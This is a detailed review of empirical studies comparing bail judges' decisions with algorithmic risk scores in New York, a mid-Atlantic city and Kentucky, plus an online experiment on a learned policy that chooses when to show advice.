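The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on data about New York City defendants and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the only risk New York asked its judges to consider. Other categories of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation, as did racial disparities.

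These figures are upper limits. An algorithm that jails the same share of defendants as the judges but chooses different people must release some whom the judges jailed. There is no record of how those people would have behaved if released, so the simulation relies partly on estimates.

Judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing many of the people the algorithm ranked as most likely to miss court. They also gave the current charge too much weight, which made them too likely to release someone with a minor new charge and a long history of missed hearings, and too likely to detain someone with a serious charge and a clean record.

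Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that used the recorded facts to predict whom the judges would release. Releasing people according to this model worked better than the judges' actual decisions. The model reproduces the judges' habits, including the bad ones, without their private information or their noise. This suggests that noise worsened the decisions of New York's judges more than private information improved them.

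That describes all the judges together, so some of them could still be good. It also assumes that judges want the same things and have the same kinds of information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) drops these assumptions and tests each judge separately.

His test compares the people a judge released with the people she jailed. If she jails everyone whose risk she believes is above some line, and her beliefs are accurate on average, then every group she releases must be safer, on average, than every group she jails. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, the people she released from the tenth with the highest predicted risk missed court 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that the people she jailed from the tenth with the lowest predicted risk would have missed it at most 25 percent of the time, a limit that comes from more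 lenient judges' releases. She then released the riskier group and jailed the safer one, and no private information, however good, could explain that.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, each with at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013, and found that at least five of them (20 percent) made such mistakes. This is a minimum because the test catches only mistakes that no private information could explain. This estimate also allows for judges treating defendants differently by race and age for reasons unrelated to risk. When he allowed for differences by race and seriousness of the charge instead, the minimum was 32 percent.

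The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom judges treated as more alike than they were. When an algorithm replaced the judges who made these mistakes in only those cases, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were sometimes up to 20 percent better. This comparison used a weighted mix of missed court dates and jailings, under the least favorable assumptions the data allowed. By the same measure, letting the algorithm decide all of those judges' cases could be up to 25 percent worse, depending on the weights.

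### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

The New York studies compare judges with algorithms that the judges never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge got a risk score and a recommendation in every case. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard from 2016 to 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16 percent of defendants and release, sometimes with check-ins, for the rest.

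Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations. Eighty-three percent of defendants got out before trial.

To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers needed to know the misconduct rate if everyone below a given score were released. Judges released about 88 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and the most lenient judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 percent release, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. They repeated this for other cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate a judge might choose.

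At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent in the version published in 2025.

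Using the algorithm alone at the existing release rates would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year. A more sophisticated algorithm trained on the same facts would have lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, so the city's simple point system already captured most of the predictive information in the recorded facts.

### What the better judges did differently

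The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10 percent, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. They put the 43 judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm in a "low-skill" group and the other 19 in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group probably still includes a few judges who were worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. To see what was left, the researchers modeled each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, and split each group's gap with the algorithm into two parts:

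| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm, in percentage points | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from how they used recorded facts | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Total | −1.5 | +3.5 |

"Everything else" is private information and noise, and it accounts for most of the difference. This is about as close as court records come to measuring the value of private information. The high-skill judges used private information to lower misconduct by 1.7 points, while the low-skill judges would have done better to stick to their own habits.

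Some of the private information was in the written report that judges received, which includes facts the algorithm ignores, such as an out-of-state address. Among defendants with the same score and similar records, low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with such an address, and high-skill judges were 3 percentage points less likely. An out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges also put less weight than high-skill judges on a violent charge against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

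But facts like these explain very little of the gap. When the researchers added them to the model, the predictable part for low-skill judges rose only from 0.7 to about 1 point. Most of what the better judges knew is still unidentified. Judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing, so some of it may be in details of the report that the researchers didn't code.

Low-skill judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed, though the difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Across all judges, release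 rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct rate did not detectably fall, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they consider when deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill and low-skill judges gave similar weight to facts the algorithm uses, such as past convictions, but high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race. The answers fit the court data, in which low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

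If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she forecasts no better than other judges. Some of the 1.7 points attributed to skill may therefore come from choosing better release conditions, and showing or hiding a risk score would have little to do with that.

### Choosing by judge or by case

If certain judges make the better decisions, a court could let only those judges override the algorithm. The high-skill group heard about a fifth of the cases. On the estimates above, letting only that group override the algorithm would have lowered the city's misconduct rate by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 points if no judge could override it, so the group's discretion added roughly 0.3 points to the reduction. That is probably an overestimate, because the same data were used to sort the judges into groups and to measure how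 well each group did, and some of the 19 were simply lucky.

The differences between judges weren't all luck, though. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second, on average. But a court would need hundreds of a judge's decisions to judge her skill with much confidence, and a new judge has made none. A judge's background is a poor substitute for that record. Of seven traits, including experience, party and having a law degree, only having been a police officer predicted skill. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

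Choosing case by case is harder still, because good and bad overrides look the same in the records. If two judges override the algorithm for defendants with the same score and the same record, and only one judge is right, no policy based only on recorded facts can distinguish the two cases. That would require information about who the judge is or what she thought before seeing the score.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, suggest a way to find cases in which a judge may know something that isn't in the data. They fitted sets of simple rules to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for decisions that none of a magistrate's well-fitting rules could explain. These made up 2 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the files for a sample of them, and every one involved an error in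 the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked.

A departure from a judge's usual pattern could therefore be a useful warning that the score leaves something out. If the record is wrong, a score computed from it may be wrong too. But the study didn't track what defendants did afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the extra details improved the decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, departures from the usual pattern helped in one group of judges and hurt in the other.

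Rambachan's results suggest the simpler rule of showing the score when predicted risk is very high or very low, where judges' mistakes are easiest to prove. But he tested letting an algorithm make those decisions, and a judge who only sees a score can ignore it. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw a detention recommendation for every defendant in the top risk category, and more than half of those defendants still got out.

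Every judge in that city had the algorithm's score, so the 2.4-point gap measures the error that remained after they had seen it, not the value of the advice. They might have done much worse without the score. That includes the high-skill judges, who had the score when they beat the algorithm, so their results are no reason to stop showing it to them.

Angelova and colleagues propose other ways to use what the good judges know, none of which requires hiding the score from anyone. A city could add the facts these judges rely on to the algorithm, or teach the other judges to look for them. It could also regularly tell judges which people they released went on to commit misconduct.

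### Other aims, missing outcomes and few judges

All these comparisons treat the judge as someone trying to keep misconduct down. She might instead care mostly about violent crime, or want to spare a parent from jail. The mid-Atlantic city's rules allow judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but rules don't settle what judges actually do. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with other definitions of misconduct, for particular kinds of cases and with other statistical methods:

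| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Failure to appear only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
| More flexible line for the missing outcomes | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time of arrest | 97% | 41% |

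In every row of the table, most judges do worse than the algorithm. A special concern for violent crime doesn't explain this, because judges did slightly worse on it. The evidence that most judges do worse than chance is much weaker, with estimates of the share who do ranging from 14 to 92 percent.

The share of good judges is also uncertain. It is 100 percent minus the figure in the middle column, which gives a range of 2 to 24 percent. Even in the main analysis, the estimate of 10 percent has a margin of error from zero to about 22 percent.

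These checks would miss some motives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct rates changed little, and the shift presumably did not come from better forecasting. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* likewise finds signs in Kentucky that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Rambachan shows that if a judge may care about anything at all, no pattern of decisions could prove that her predictions are wrong.

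Money bail also makes it harder to tell what judges intended. The mid-Atlantic study counts defendants as released if they get out and as detained if they can't pay. Among people who got out despite a detention recommendation, 82 percent had paid money bail. Some of their judges may have set an amount they expected to keep the person in jail. The study would then record a lenient override, even though the judge had intended detention and misjudged how much the defendant could pay.

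The extended line is the other weak point. It gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if all defendants were released, while the defendants judges actually released had a rate of 15.9 percent. If both figures are right, the rate for the jailed 17 percent would be only about 9 percent, meaning that judges jailed people who were much safer than those they released, which is hard to believe. If the jailed defendants had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendations, about 20 percent would have committed misconduct. The 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and at the top of that range the rate for the jailed group would be about 21 percent, which would mean the judges did better than chance on average.

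The comparison with the algorithm depends less on the line because judges had already released most of the people the algorithm would release. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the worst case for everyone beyond it.

Finally, these studies cover few judges, in unusual courts. Rambachan's 20 percent is five judges. The mid-Atlantic judges held video hearings of under five minutes, typically asked the defendant nothing, and had usually decided beforehand, so they probably learned little that wasn't in the algorithm's data. A judge who questions defendants and hears from both lawyers has more information, and in the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge.

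## A natural experiment in Kentucky: recommendations for some defendants only

Kentucky's records can show what judges would have decided without a recommendation, unlike those of the mid-Atlantic city, where judges had one in every case. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for defendants below a certain risk score and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could already get the risk score, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation by itself.

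Kentucky's legislators chose which cases would get a recommendation with the aim of jailing fewer people, not improving judges' decisions. They varied only the recommendation, so the study can't show what would happen if a court hid the score. But Kentucky is a rare case of real judges getting advice about some defendants and not others.

### What changed in June 2011

At the time, Kentucky's pretrial staff used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, that gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24. They told the judge, usually by telephone, only whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

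A hypothetical defendant with another charge pending (7 points), a prior misdemeanor conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) would have 13 points, which is moderate risk. If he also had no verified means of support, he would have 14 points and be high risk. From June 8, 2011, the judge would hear a recommendation of "lenient bail", Albright's term for release without money, if he had 13 points, and no recommendation if he had 14.

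A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The legislators were asking for much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90 percent of cases had low or moderate scores, but before the law only 32 percent of cases got lenient bail. To match what judges were already doing, the cut-off would have had to be 4 points instead of 14.

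### Two ways to measure the effect

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011, when the state last adjusted the checklist, to June 2013, just before it switched to the PSA. She left out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because those cases would have changed the mix of defendants.

Her first method compares changes over time between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, and high-risk defendants, who did not. If nothing else affected the groups differently, any extra rise in lenient bail in the first group is due to the law. Lenient bail rose by about 16 percentage points more in that group, from a base of 31 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The two groups had moved in parallel before the law, which supports the comparison, but the data cover less than three months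 before it.

The second method compares only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is nearly the same risk as someone with 14, so a sharp difference in how often they get lenient bail should reflect how the system treats them. After the law, the difference was 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation didn't cause all of it, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these were also true before the law, when the difference was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

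This subtraction works only if the other differences at the cut-off stayed the same. The difference in felony convictions did stay the same, but the role of the risk levels may have changed. Before the law, staff and judges did not have to discuss the risk level in their call, but afterwards they did. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not:

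| Boundary | What changes there after the law | Jump before | Jump after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 points | Label and recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 to 6 points | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If judges respond the same way whenever they hear the label, the old jump of 7.9 points and the new one of 9.9 imply that they were already using it in about 80 percent of cases. The label's effect at the upper boundary could then be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points. Hearing it in the remaining fifth of cases would add at most 1.6 points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, this is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

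That range covers uncertainty about the label's effect but not the chance variation in the estimates behind it, which is considerable because so few cases date from before the law. The lower limit also depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower limit at about zero. The 80 percent figure is based on a 2.0-point difference that is not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with judges having used the levels every time, but they can't establish the exact share.

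The estimated size of the effect has also varied with the method. For defendants who scored exactly 13 points, the first method gives a rise of 10.1 points. An earlier version of the paper reported an increase of almost 50 percent near the cut-off, and McKay (2025) repeats that figure in *Who decides?*.

Albright also ran a simpler check that doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure, using only people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. Judges can easily see without a tool that these defendants are low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This increase is harder to attribute to judges learning the defendants' risk levels, so it is better evidence that the recommendation itself had an effect.

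### Protection from blame

Albright attributes the effect to the blame judges face when a release goes wrong. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she sets bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the people who wrote it. Albright says in McKay's article that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

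In her model, the judge compares two expected costs to herself:

- Lenient bail: the chance of misconduct × the blame for it
- Money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to her of jailing him

The model assumes that a judge who set money bail gets no blame if the defendant pays and then commits misconduct, since she can point out that she was strict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge weighs the blame for misconduct at 10 and the downside of jailing someone at 4, and that half the people with money bail stay in jail. Money bail then has an expected downside of 2, so she sets lenient bail whenever she puts the risk of misconduct below 20 percent. If a recommendation reduces the blame to 6, that threshold rises to 33 percent. A defendant whose risk she puts at 30 percent would get money bail without the recommendation and lenient bail with it, although her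 forecast is the same.

Lenient bail increased at every score from 0 to 13, including among defendants whose low risk was obvious, and the rates for high-risk defendants hardly changed. The rival explanation, that judges learned something about risk, doesn't account for this increase. The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so a judge who knew the level could learn nothing more about the defendant from the recommendation.

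This is good evidence against the simplest version of the learning explanation, but it doesn't prove that blame was the reason. Judges heard "moderate" without a probability, so some may have concluded from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. That would be a kind of learning, though it wouldn't explain the change for first-time misdemeanor defendants. Other judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked. The court data don't include judges' reasons, and the direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a low bail that went against the defendant's risk assessment.

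Angelova and colleagues found that judges followed detention recommendations more often just before an election, when a visible mistake could do them more harm. Worry about blame would explain this. Misconduct hardly changed as a result, although one might have expected fewer overrides to reduce it. The elections were competitive and partisan, so the result may not apply to judges who are appointed or run unopposed.

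### What an advising policy would take away

In most of the theory, advice is information that changes a judge's forecast. The Kentucky result suggests that advice can also change a decision without changing the forecast, an effect that a policy designed around forecasts would not account for.

Suppose a policy withholds the algorithm's advice because it predicts that a judge will correctly assess a defendant as safe. Without a recommendation to release him, she would take all the blame if she turned out to be wrong, so she may set money bail for a man she believes is safe. Withholding the advice would then make her decision worse, even though the policy correctly predicted her assessment.

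Withholding a recommendation can also help. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than she would have been with no recommendation. If there is good reason to think the algorithm is wrong, hiding its advice frees her to act on what she knows. So the direction of the advice matters as well as its accuracy. A lenient recommendation will tend to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, whether or not it gives the judge new information, and a recommendation to detain will tend to do the reverse.

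Kentucky's judges set lenient bail for high-risk defendants at nearly the same rate before and after the law. This gives little support to the worry that judges who get selective advice will treat the absence of a recommendation as a hint, in this case to be strict. The result may not hold for a learned policy, because these judges were still told that a defendant was high risk and could see exactly why there was no recommendation. The Kentucky data also can't show whether people respond more to advice they get less often (the scarcity effect), because nine in ten cases came with a recommendation.

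### Some judges followed it more than others

Kentucky gave the same recommendation to everyone with the same score, but white defendants benefited more from it. In the 2024 version of her paper, Albright estimates that among defendants with low or moderate scores, the rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards the rates differed by about 10 points. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, with a wide margin of error of about 7 points either way.

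Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points across all cases even if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges' overrides accounted for the rest of the actual 9.3-point gap.

Most of the racial difference seems to come from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

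It is unclear why they responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer judges less political protection in more racially mixed places. The relationship remained when she accounted for other explanations, including judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates. But it lost statistical significance once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so it could partly reflect a difference between urban and rural counties. The 2025 version of the paper leaves this analysis out, which is another reason to treat the finding as less settled than the main result.

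The pattern is still a warning for anyone designing an adviser that adapts to each judge. TeamRules, for example, withholds advice that a person will probably reject, to save their attention. In Kentucky, an adviser like that would have given fewer lenient recommendations to the judges who ignored them most, who also saw more Black defendants. This would have saved those judges some time, but Black defendants would have lost even the smaller benefit they got.

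### How long the effect lasted

Megan Stevenson's earlier study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the same reform changed bail decisions considerably at first, but that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's main figures are averages over two years, which can hide a decline.

Stevenson also found that releases from jail rose far less than lenient bail decisions did, presumably in part because many of the people spared money bail would have paid it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that releases rose by 4 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with Albright's 16-point rise in lenient bail. Full compliance would have increased releases by 37 points. According to Stevenson, missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The recommendation made judges more lenient, but there is no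 sign that it made them better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The blame explanation doesn't easily account for the fading, because the law stayed in force and judges could still point to it. Judges may have found that it protected them less than they had hoped, or they may have just stopped paying attention. Either way, a court could easily overestimate the value of advice by measuring it in the first few months of a new policy.

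### Whether the law allows selective advice

Kentucky and New Jersey both require scores for broad groups of defendants. Section 431.066 of Kentucky's statutes requires the court to consider the risk assessment of any defendant whom pretrial staff could identify and assess. Under New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, pretrial staff prepare a risk assessment, with recommended release conditions, for defendants charged on a warrant. Defendants who get a summons normally go home without an assessment. A New Jersey judge who departs from the recommendation when setting release conditions must explain why in writing, which probably makes overriding it feel riskier.

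A court in either state would therefore probably need a change in the law before it could hide scores from judges in selected cases. Asking the judge for an unassisted prediction and then always showing her the score looks easier to fit within the existing rules, which require her to consider the score before she decides but don't forbid her from forming a view first. Selective recommendations have a precedent in Kentucky, where the 2011 law required the risk level in every call but attached a recommendation only to some. In New Jersey the recommendation is part of the assessment, so withholding it would probably need new legislation too.

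## A controlled experiment: a learned policy chooses when to advise

Noti and Chen used a model trained on people's past forecasts to choose when to give advice, whereas Kentucky wrote a cut-off into law. They tested the model with online workers, and their experiment comes closest to a direct test of an advising policy for pretrial risk scores.

### What happens when people see every score

The idea came from two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the earlier one, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 25 defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to commit misconduct if released. 250 workers made their predictions without a risk score, and the other 304 saw one with every description.

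People who worked alone averaged a quadratic score of 0.756, and people who saw the risk score averaged 0.786. The algorithm scored 0.807, so seeing its forecasts closed about 59 percent of the gap. Copying the risk score every time would have closed all of it. The ten people who said they had done so averaged 0.81, the best result for any strategy that participants described. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to do worse.

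Later that year Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting the risk score to 1,156 workers, who judged 40 defendants each. The best was "Update", in which people made an unassisted prediction, then always saw the risk score and could revise. They averaged 0.782, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score from the start, 0.750 for people who never saw it and 0.803 for the algorithm. Explaining the risk score did not clearly improve results. Telling people after each prediction what the defendant had done lowered the average to 0.751, because many of them switched to predictions near 0 or 100 percent.

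People were also bad at knowing when to trust the algorithm. The researchers presented its pretrial forecasts in five ways, and people did not rely more on the more accurate forecasts in any of them. In three, people relied less on the more accurate forecasts.

Noti and Chen went back to the data from the Update group. In 66 percent of cases, the person's unassisted prediction was at least as close to the outcome as the risk score. It was strictly closer in 36 percent, and in 32 percent of those cases the person's forecast got worse after they saw the score. The algorithm therefore worsened a better human forecast in 11 or 12 of every 100 cases. A model might be able to spot these cases if people can't.

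### Training the policy

The risk model, which came from Green and Chen, uses five facts about a defendant: age, type of offense, number of past arrests, number of past convictions and whether they have missed court before. Its AUC is about 0.66, similar to that of tools courts use.

The advising policy is a second model that decides only whether to show the first model's forecast. Noti and Chen kept the two models separate so that the risk score would remain a forecast rather than a number chosen to sway people's decisions.

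They trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by the 250 workers who had worked alone in Green and Chen's earlier experiment. Each example contained the defendant's record (without race or gender), the risk score and the worker's prediction. Following the accuracy rule, they labeled an example "advise" if the risk score was strictly closer to the outcome than the worker's prediction, which was true of about a third of the examples.

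Noti and Chen then enlarged the data in two steps:

- They copied each defendant's record six times with the age changed by up to three years, leaving out anyone this would make too young. This turned 500 cases into 3,251 and 6,250 predictions into 40,529.
- For each case, they simulated as many predictions again by drawing from a smoothed version of the real ones, which brought the total to 81,058.

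The enlarged data was meant to prepare the policy for new people and new cases, but it still contained the outcomes of only 500 real defendants.

The policy is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person's prediction is above 50 percent. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data. The policy averages the results of 400 trees to estimate the probability that the risk score will be closer to the outcome than the person's prediction.

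The policy shows the risk score when this probability is above 0.42. Noti and Chen chose that cutoff so that the policy would advise in a third of the training cases, the same share in which advice was right. Taken at face value, a probability between 0.42 and 0.5 means the risk score is probably no better than the person's own prediction, but the policy still shows it.

The labels probably also tilt the policy towards correcting overestimates of risk rather than underestimates. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30 percent and the algorithm says exactly that. Such defendants commit no misconduct 70 percent of the time, and in those cases the algorithm is closer to the outcome than a person who predicts 50 percent, but further from it than a person who predicts 10 percent. The labels therefore favor advising the first person and not the second. Under the quadratic rule, both are equally far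 off on average and would gain equally from seeing the risk score.

The algorithm's forecasts in Green and Chen's earlier experiment ranged only from 10 to 60 percent, so most cases are probably like this one. A policy trained on such labels will tend to lower high predictions and leave low ones unchanged. This is an inference from the labels, not Noti and Chen's finding, but it fits the errors people later made.

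### One defendant, five groups

Noti and Chen tested the policy on 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged 50 defendants, drawn at random from the 300 that Green and Chen had used in their later experiment. One sample description presents a 35-year-old Black man arrested for a property crime. He has ten earlier arrests and three earlier convictions. He has been released before trial in the past and has never missed court.

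The worker chooses a probability of misconduct in steps of 10 points. Suppose the worker says 70 percent and the risk score is 40 percent (both numbers are invented). What happens next depends on the worker's group:

- No Advice: the 70 percent stands, and the worker goes on to the next defendant.
- Update: the worker always sees the 40 percent and can revise.
- Random: the worker has a 30 percent chance of seeing it.
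- Learned: the random forest takes the record, the 70 percent and the 40 percent, and the worker sees the risk score if the result is above 0.42.
- Omniscient: the worker sees the risk score if the man did not in fact commit misconduct, because 40 percent is then closer to the truth than 70. If he did, the worker does not see it.

Workers got $2 plus a bonus of up to $3, or up to 6 cents per defendant, based on their quadratic scores. If a defendant committed no misconduct, a final answer of 70 percent would earn about 3 cents and an answer of 40 percent about 5 cents. Workers never found out whether any defendant had committed misconduct.

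The Random group tests whether giving advice less often is enough to improve forecasts, regardless of which cases get it. If the Learned group does better than the Random group, the choice of cases should be the reason. The two groups also got different messages, though. The Random group saw only the algorithm's forecast, while the Learned group was told that their current prediction was likely to have a high error and advised to "improve" it, which could have made them take the advice more seriously. The Learned and Update groups also differ in how often they got advice.

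Noti and Chen treat Omniscient as an upper limit on what better training could achieve, but no real policy could get near it. In the example of a person who predicts 10 percent when the true risk is 30, a perfect forecaster would say 30 percent and earn an average quadratic score of 0.79. The Omniscient policy would leave the 10 percent alone whenever no misconduct occurred and show the 30 percent whenever it did. If the person always adopted the advice, the average would be 0.85, which is higher than the perfect forecaster's score because the policy uses the outcome itself to decide when to advise.

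### How well the policy chose

| Group | Participants | Advice rightly given or withheld | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 258 | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Random | 200 | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Update | 220 | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned | 218 | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Omniscient | 200 | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | – | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |

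In cases with people and defendants that were new to it, the learned policy's choice of whether to advise matched the accuracy rule, judged in hindsight, 74.1 percent of the time. It gave advice in 37 percent of cases, and about two thirds of that advice was closer to the outcome than the person's own prediction. In 13 percent of all cases, it withheld the risk score when showing it would have been right under that rule.

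The 52.5 percent for No Advice makes the learned policy look better than it was. In the Learned group, people's unassisted predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm in 62.5 percent of cases, so a policy of never advising them would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. The learned policy's real advantage over doing nothing is therefore about 12 points. (People in the Learned group made better unassisted predictions relative to the algorithm, apparently because they learned from the advice they got.)

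The Learned group's final forecasts were better than those of the No Advice, Random and Update groups under both scoring rules, and the differences are statistically significant. Noti and Chen report similar results using the AUC and another scoring rule. By Green and Chen's measure, the Learned group closed about 76 percent of the gap between people alone and the algorithm, and the Update group closed 61 percent. In the 2019 experiment, the Update group closed 60 percent.

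The Random group's low score is evidence against simply giving advice less often. People in that group followed advice much more readily than those in the Update group, but they got it in only a quarter of cases, and often in the wrong ones.

These gains are measured against a weak group of unaided forecasters. The No Advice group scored 0.719, while people working alone on the same 300 defendants in 2019 scored 0.750. The 2019 Update group, which received constant advice, scored 0.782, about the same as the Learned group. Random assignment makes the comparison within Noti and Chen's experiment fair, but the size of the benefit may depend a lot on who takes part.

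### Did people match the algorithm?

Noti and Chen conclude that people with the learned policy performed about as well as the algorithm, because they did better than it under the linear rule and worse under the quadratic rule. This is less impressive when compared with how well someone would do by giving the same answer for every defendant. The calculations below are not from Noti and Chen's paper and require only the scoring formulas and the share of defendants who committed misconduct.

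Noti and Chen give that share as 32.6 percent. It is 32.3 percent in Green and Chen's figures for the same 300 defendants, and the difference probably comes from which defendants the workers happened to draw. Using 32.3 percent would change the results by at most 0.003.

A person who answers 30 percent every time has an error of 0.7 in 32.6 percent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. The average quadratic score is therefore

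1 − (0.326 × 0.7² + 0.674 × 0.3²) = 0.780

A person who answers 0 every time is exactly right in 67.4 percent of cases and completely wrong in the others, which gives 0.674 under either rule.

| Forecasts | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0.780 | 0.570 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Update group | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned group | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Algorithm | 0.801 | about 0.60 |

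Under the quadratic rule, the Learned group did no better than someone who answered 30 percent every time. Under the linear rule, the group did beat the algorithm, but someone who always answered 0 would have beaten both, and even the Omniscient group. The linear result mostly shows that the linear rule favors lower forecasts. The claim that people matched the algorithm is therefore weak, because they fell short of it under the quadratic rule, the only one of the two that rewards honest probabilities.

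Green and Chen's participants did no better by this standard. In their earlier experiment, 29.8 percent of the defendants committed misconduct, and predicting a 30 percent risk for every defendant would have scored 0.791. People who saw every risk score got 0.786.

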